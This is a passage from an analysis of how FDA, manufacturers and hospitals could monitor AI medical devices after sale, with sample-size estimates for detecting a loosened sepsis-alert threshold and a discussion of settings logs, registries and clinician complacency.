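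That result does not prove that validation prevents recalls, since companies that validate their products may differ in other ways. It also provides little evidence about settings. Lee and colleagues grouped the recalls by the cause the manufacturer gave, and 109 of the 182 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, but they had no category for a hospital's configuration. The study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it would miss a manufacturer that used such an update to narrow the options on its settings screen.

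Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, added safety notices from 18 European countries. Companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices, including 12 of the 31 with a reported problem in how people used them and 31 of the other 872. After adjustment, the hazard of recall was about three times as high for devices with such a problem, but the 95% credible interval for this ratio ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

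A loosened setting could fall into that "usage" category, along with many unrelated mistakes. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report or notice in either source. Differences in names may have prevented some matches, but companies often seem to learn of problems in other ways, such as their own testing.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found adverse event reports for only 5.2% of cleared AI devices, a lower rate than for other 510(k) devices. This could mean that the AI devices are safer or that their errors go unrecognized. According to *From model failure to system harm* (2026), the published research contains no estimate of AI-related harm as a share of total use.

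### How many patients would it take to notice?

A manufacturer could skip the incident reports and measure sensitivity directly. In the earlier example with 10,000 patients, moving from the lower to the higher threshold cut sensitivity from 90% to 75%. The number of sepsis cases needed to detect a fall from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is approximately:

*n* = {[1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)}²

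The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. One hospital would need 41 sepsis cases, which means data on about 2,000 patients if 2% of them have sepsis.

A loosened threshold is much harder to detect if the manufacturer pools its customers' data. Suppose it has 20 hospitals of equal size and one of them loosens the threshold. Pooled sensitivity falls only from 90% to 89.25%. Because this fall is one-twentieth of the fall at that hospital, detecting it takes more than 300 times as many cases, or about 12,800.

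The table assumes that each hospital has 5,000 adult encounters a year.

| What someone monitors | Change | Patients needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at the one hospital | 90% to 75% | About 2,000 | 5 months |
| Pooled sensitivity at 20 hospitals | 90% to 89.25% | About 640,000 | 6.4 years |
| Share of patients flagged at the one hospital | 11.6% to 4.4% | About 130 | 9 days |
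| A log of settings | Lower to higher threshold | None | None |

In the five months it takes to detect the change at the one hospital, the alert would miss about six more sepsis cases than it would have at the lower threshold. In the 6.4 years detection takes with pooled data, the alert would miss about 96 more.

The estimate of five months is optimistic because it assumes the hospital's original sensitivity was known to be 90%. If the hospital has to estimate that figure from its own patients, it needs about 100 cases before the change and 100 after it, which takes two years. A manufacturer that checks all 20 hospitals separately at the 5% level would get an average of one false alarm per round of checks, even if no hospital had changed anything. Tightening the test to prevent this raises the number of cases needed at each hospital from 41 to 72.

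The hospital also has to know which patients had sepsis. If doctors never diagnose half of the cases that the alert misses, the calculation leaves those patients out, and sensitivity at the higher threshold appears to be 86% when it is 75%.

The share of patients the system flags is a much better early signal, because counting alerts doesn't require a diagnosis. The share can also fall for harmless reasons, such as healthier patients, or because a laboratory feed has failed. A sudden drop would give the manufacturer a reason to call the hospital, which could then check the threshold.

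None of these measurements would detect that a hospital had turned off the confirmation step, because the alert would still flag the same patients. In the earlier example, this change caused about one extra life-threatening allergic reaction per 10,000 patients at the lower threshold. A hospital with 5,000 encounters a year would see one extra reaction about every two years, too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern.

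### What a settings log would add

A log would show either change immediately. It would need to record only the date, the ward, the old and new values, and who made the change.

The log would also make other data more useful. A manufacturer that knew which hospitals used the higher threshold could compare their results with those of other hospitals instead of averaging all hospitals together. An investigator who received a report of a death could look up the threshold in use that day. FDA could add a field for settings to its reporting form, and software could fill it in automatically so that nurses would not have to find the values.

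A manufacturer cannot tell from a log whether a changed setting was harmful. A hospital may have raised its threshold for good reasons and tested the result, and a manufacturer that treated every change as a violation would encourage hospitals to hide them. The log is most useful for prompting a check at the hospital.

### FDA's three options for monitoring

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests three ways to monitor generative devices, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The manufacturer could rerun the premarket benchmark periodically, have clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, or watch for declining performance as patients, data or parts of the model change.

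Repeat benchmarking detects a loosened setting only if the test runs on the hospital's own configuration. If the manufacturer tests the default version in its laboratory, it will get the same good result every time, even if customers have changed their settings. A hospital that ran the original test cases through its own installation would get a different result as soon as the threshold changed. The hospital would not need months of new patients to rule out chance, because the cases are the same and a fixed model gives each one the same score.

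In 2024, Innolitics proposed a nightly test that would use artificial patient data made to resemble each hospital's patients. Innolitics designed the test to detect changes in an outside supplier's model, but it could also detect a change in settings.

**Clinician review of samples** works well for errors that are common and visible. If clinicians had the transcripts and graded TORTUS notes the same way the company's software does, reviewing about 40 notes would be enough to detect a rise in drift from 20% to 39%, the real-world rates with both safeguards on and with both off.

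The same method works badly for missed sepsis. Reviewing alerts reveals false alarms but no missed cases, so clinicians would have to read the charts of patients the software did not flag. A random sample of 200 such charts would contain, on average, about one missed case at the higher threshold and half a case at the lower one. Clinicians would learn more by reviewing patients who scored just below the threshold.

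Drift detection would reveal a loosened threshold only if the software tracked alerts. Moving a threshold changes neither the patients' data nor their scores, so a system that tracks only those would miss the change.

FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. An AI supervisor could check every note instead of a sample, but it may overlook the same errors as the device, especially if both use the same foundation model.

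### Could more monitoring justify less evidence before sale?

FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale if there is more monitoring afterward. FDA has not adopted this idea, and formal policy could take months or years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA accepted the first change control plans in 2020, years before Congress gave them a legal basis. The agency could similarly start applying this idea in individual decisions before it publishes a rule.

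Innolitics makes the strongest case for trading premarket studies for postmarket monitoring. A premarket study tests one version of a device on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues for as long as the device is in use and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics's description of premarket studies is accurate, though the company would benefit from a cheaper route to market for its clients.

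Lenz notes that FDA has offered a similar trade before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also thinks the agency may need new legal powers over monitoring. Coleman and Pencina explain in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) that FDA can already order a manufacturer to study a marketed device under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, but FDA regards that power as limited and says it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly.

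On April 1, 2026, four months before it published the paper, FDA refused a petition to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review, including software that detects disease or prioritizes urgent scans. It cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limitations of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The refusal is compatible with the paper, because reducing premarket evidence is less drastic than abolishing premarket review. But it suggests that FDA does not yet trust monitoring to replace much of that review.

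The recall studies also support the skeptics. Recalls came early and mostly involved devices without reported validation, so patients were already exposed to problems that testing might have found. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective studies or granting clearances that expire unless the company produces confirmatory data. Expiring clearances would make it safer to clear a device on the promise of later monitoring, because a company that didn't do the monitoring could no longer sell the device.

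FDA received more than 100 comments on a 2025 request about measuring how AI devices perform in use. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted FDA to rely on its existing rules. Commenting on the 2026 paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that controls after sale should be proportionate to a device's risk and suited to its intended use.

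For alert thresholds, relying on surveillance instead of testing before sale would be a poor trade. Testing the whole range before sale costs little extra, while getting the same information after sale takes months and leads to missed diagnoses. The case for surveillance is stronger for customizable prompts and templates, which a company cannot test exhaustively in advance. Even then, FDA should insist on data from each hospital and a record of its configuration, since a dangerous setting could go unnoticed in pooled results for years.

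### Who would do the watching?

FDA has asked how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should share the work of surveillance, according to Arnold & Porter. Each has only part of the information. The manufacturer can compare hospitals but usually cannot see which patients turned out to have sepsis. A hospital knows its patients' diagnoses but has no results from other hospitals to compare with its own.

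Coleman, of the think tank Paragon Health Institute, and Pencina, Duke Health's chief data scientist, propose a shared registry to solve this problem. Software at each hospital would turn patient records into anonymous summaries. The registry would then compare hospitals and alert FDA, the manufacturer and the hospitals to worrying trends. The manufacturer would never see individual records. A company that sells electronic health records could run the registry, since it is already connected to the data.

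Such a registry could detect a hospital with an unusual threshold, but the proposal might not cover the sepsis alert. Coleman and Pencina want to focus on devices that can give different outputs for the same input. They would leave a fixed sepsis model, which cannot, to ordinary safety processes. They would also wait longer between tests of devices that prove stable. That makes sense for a model that changes gradually, but an administrator can change a setting the day after a test. A change in settings should therefore trigger a new test, however stable the device has been.

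Within the hospital, the natural group to watch for a loosened setting is the committee that approves and monitors AI tools. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on overseeing these tools in September 2025. It recommends formal governance, ongoing quality checks, risk and bias assessment, staff training, and confidential reporting of AI-related safety events to independent organizations. The American College of Radiology (ACR) also stressed local acceptance testing, governance and continuous monitoring in its comments to FDA.

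For the sepsis alert, a committee could name the people allowed to change the threshold, review the number of alerts each month, and make any loosened setting expire after 90 days unless someone renews it. The team that managed infusion pump limits at Cincinnati Children's Hospital also held monthly reviews. Confidential reporting could also help a hospital admit that its setting contributed to harm, although other hospitals would learn more if the report included the setting's value.

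Not all hospitals have the staff for this monitoring. The American Hospital Association represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations, according to its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The association warned FDA against monitoring that is "overly burdensome and resource-intensive," 24x7 Magazine reported, and pointed to disparities between hospitals. A small hospital could probably still keep a log and count alerts, but it might need the manufacturer or a registry to measure sensitivity.

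### When the safeguard stays on but people stop checking

A confirmation step can become less effective even if nobody changes the settings. MHRA observed in its AI Airlock program that people tend to check a reliable tool less carefully over time. A doctor who has accepted 50 sensible orders may accept the next one without opening the patient's chart, and the settings log will still show that confirmation is on.

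In the earlier example, clinicians accept every correct alert and reject nine in ten false alarms, so at the lower threshold they accept 278 of 1,160 drafted orders, or 24%. If they came to reject only half of the false alarms, they would accept 670, or 58%, and unneeded antibiotic courses would rise from 98 to 490. If they accepted every order, the confirmation step would only delay treatment.

The software could record how often clinicians accept its orders and how long they take to decide. A rising acceptance rate is a warning sign but not proof, because the software may be producing fewer false alarms. To tell the difference, the hospital could ask a second clinician to judge a random sample of accepted orders without seeing the first clinician's decision.

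Many reports could involve this kind of failure without showing it. Babic and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that user errors and the way people applied AI devices were particularly likely to cause harm. A report of a wrongly accepted order would probably describe the clinician's mistake but omit that the same clinician had accepted each of the previous 200 orders in two seconds.
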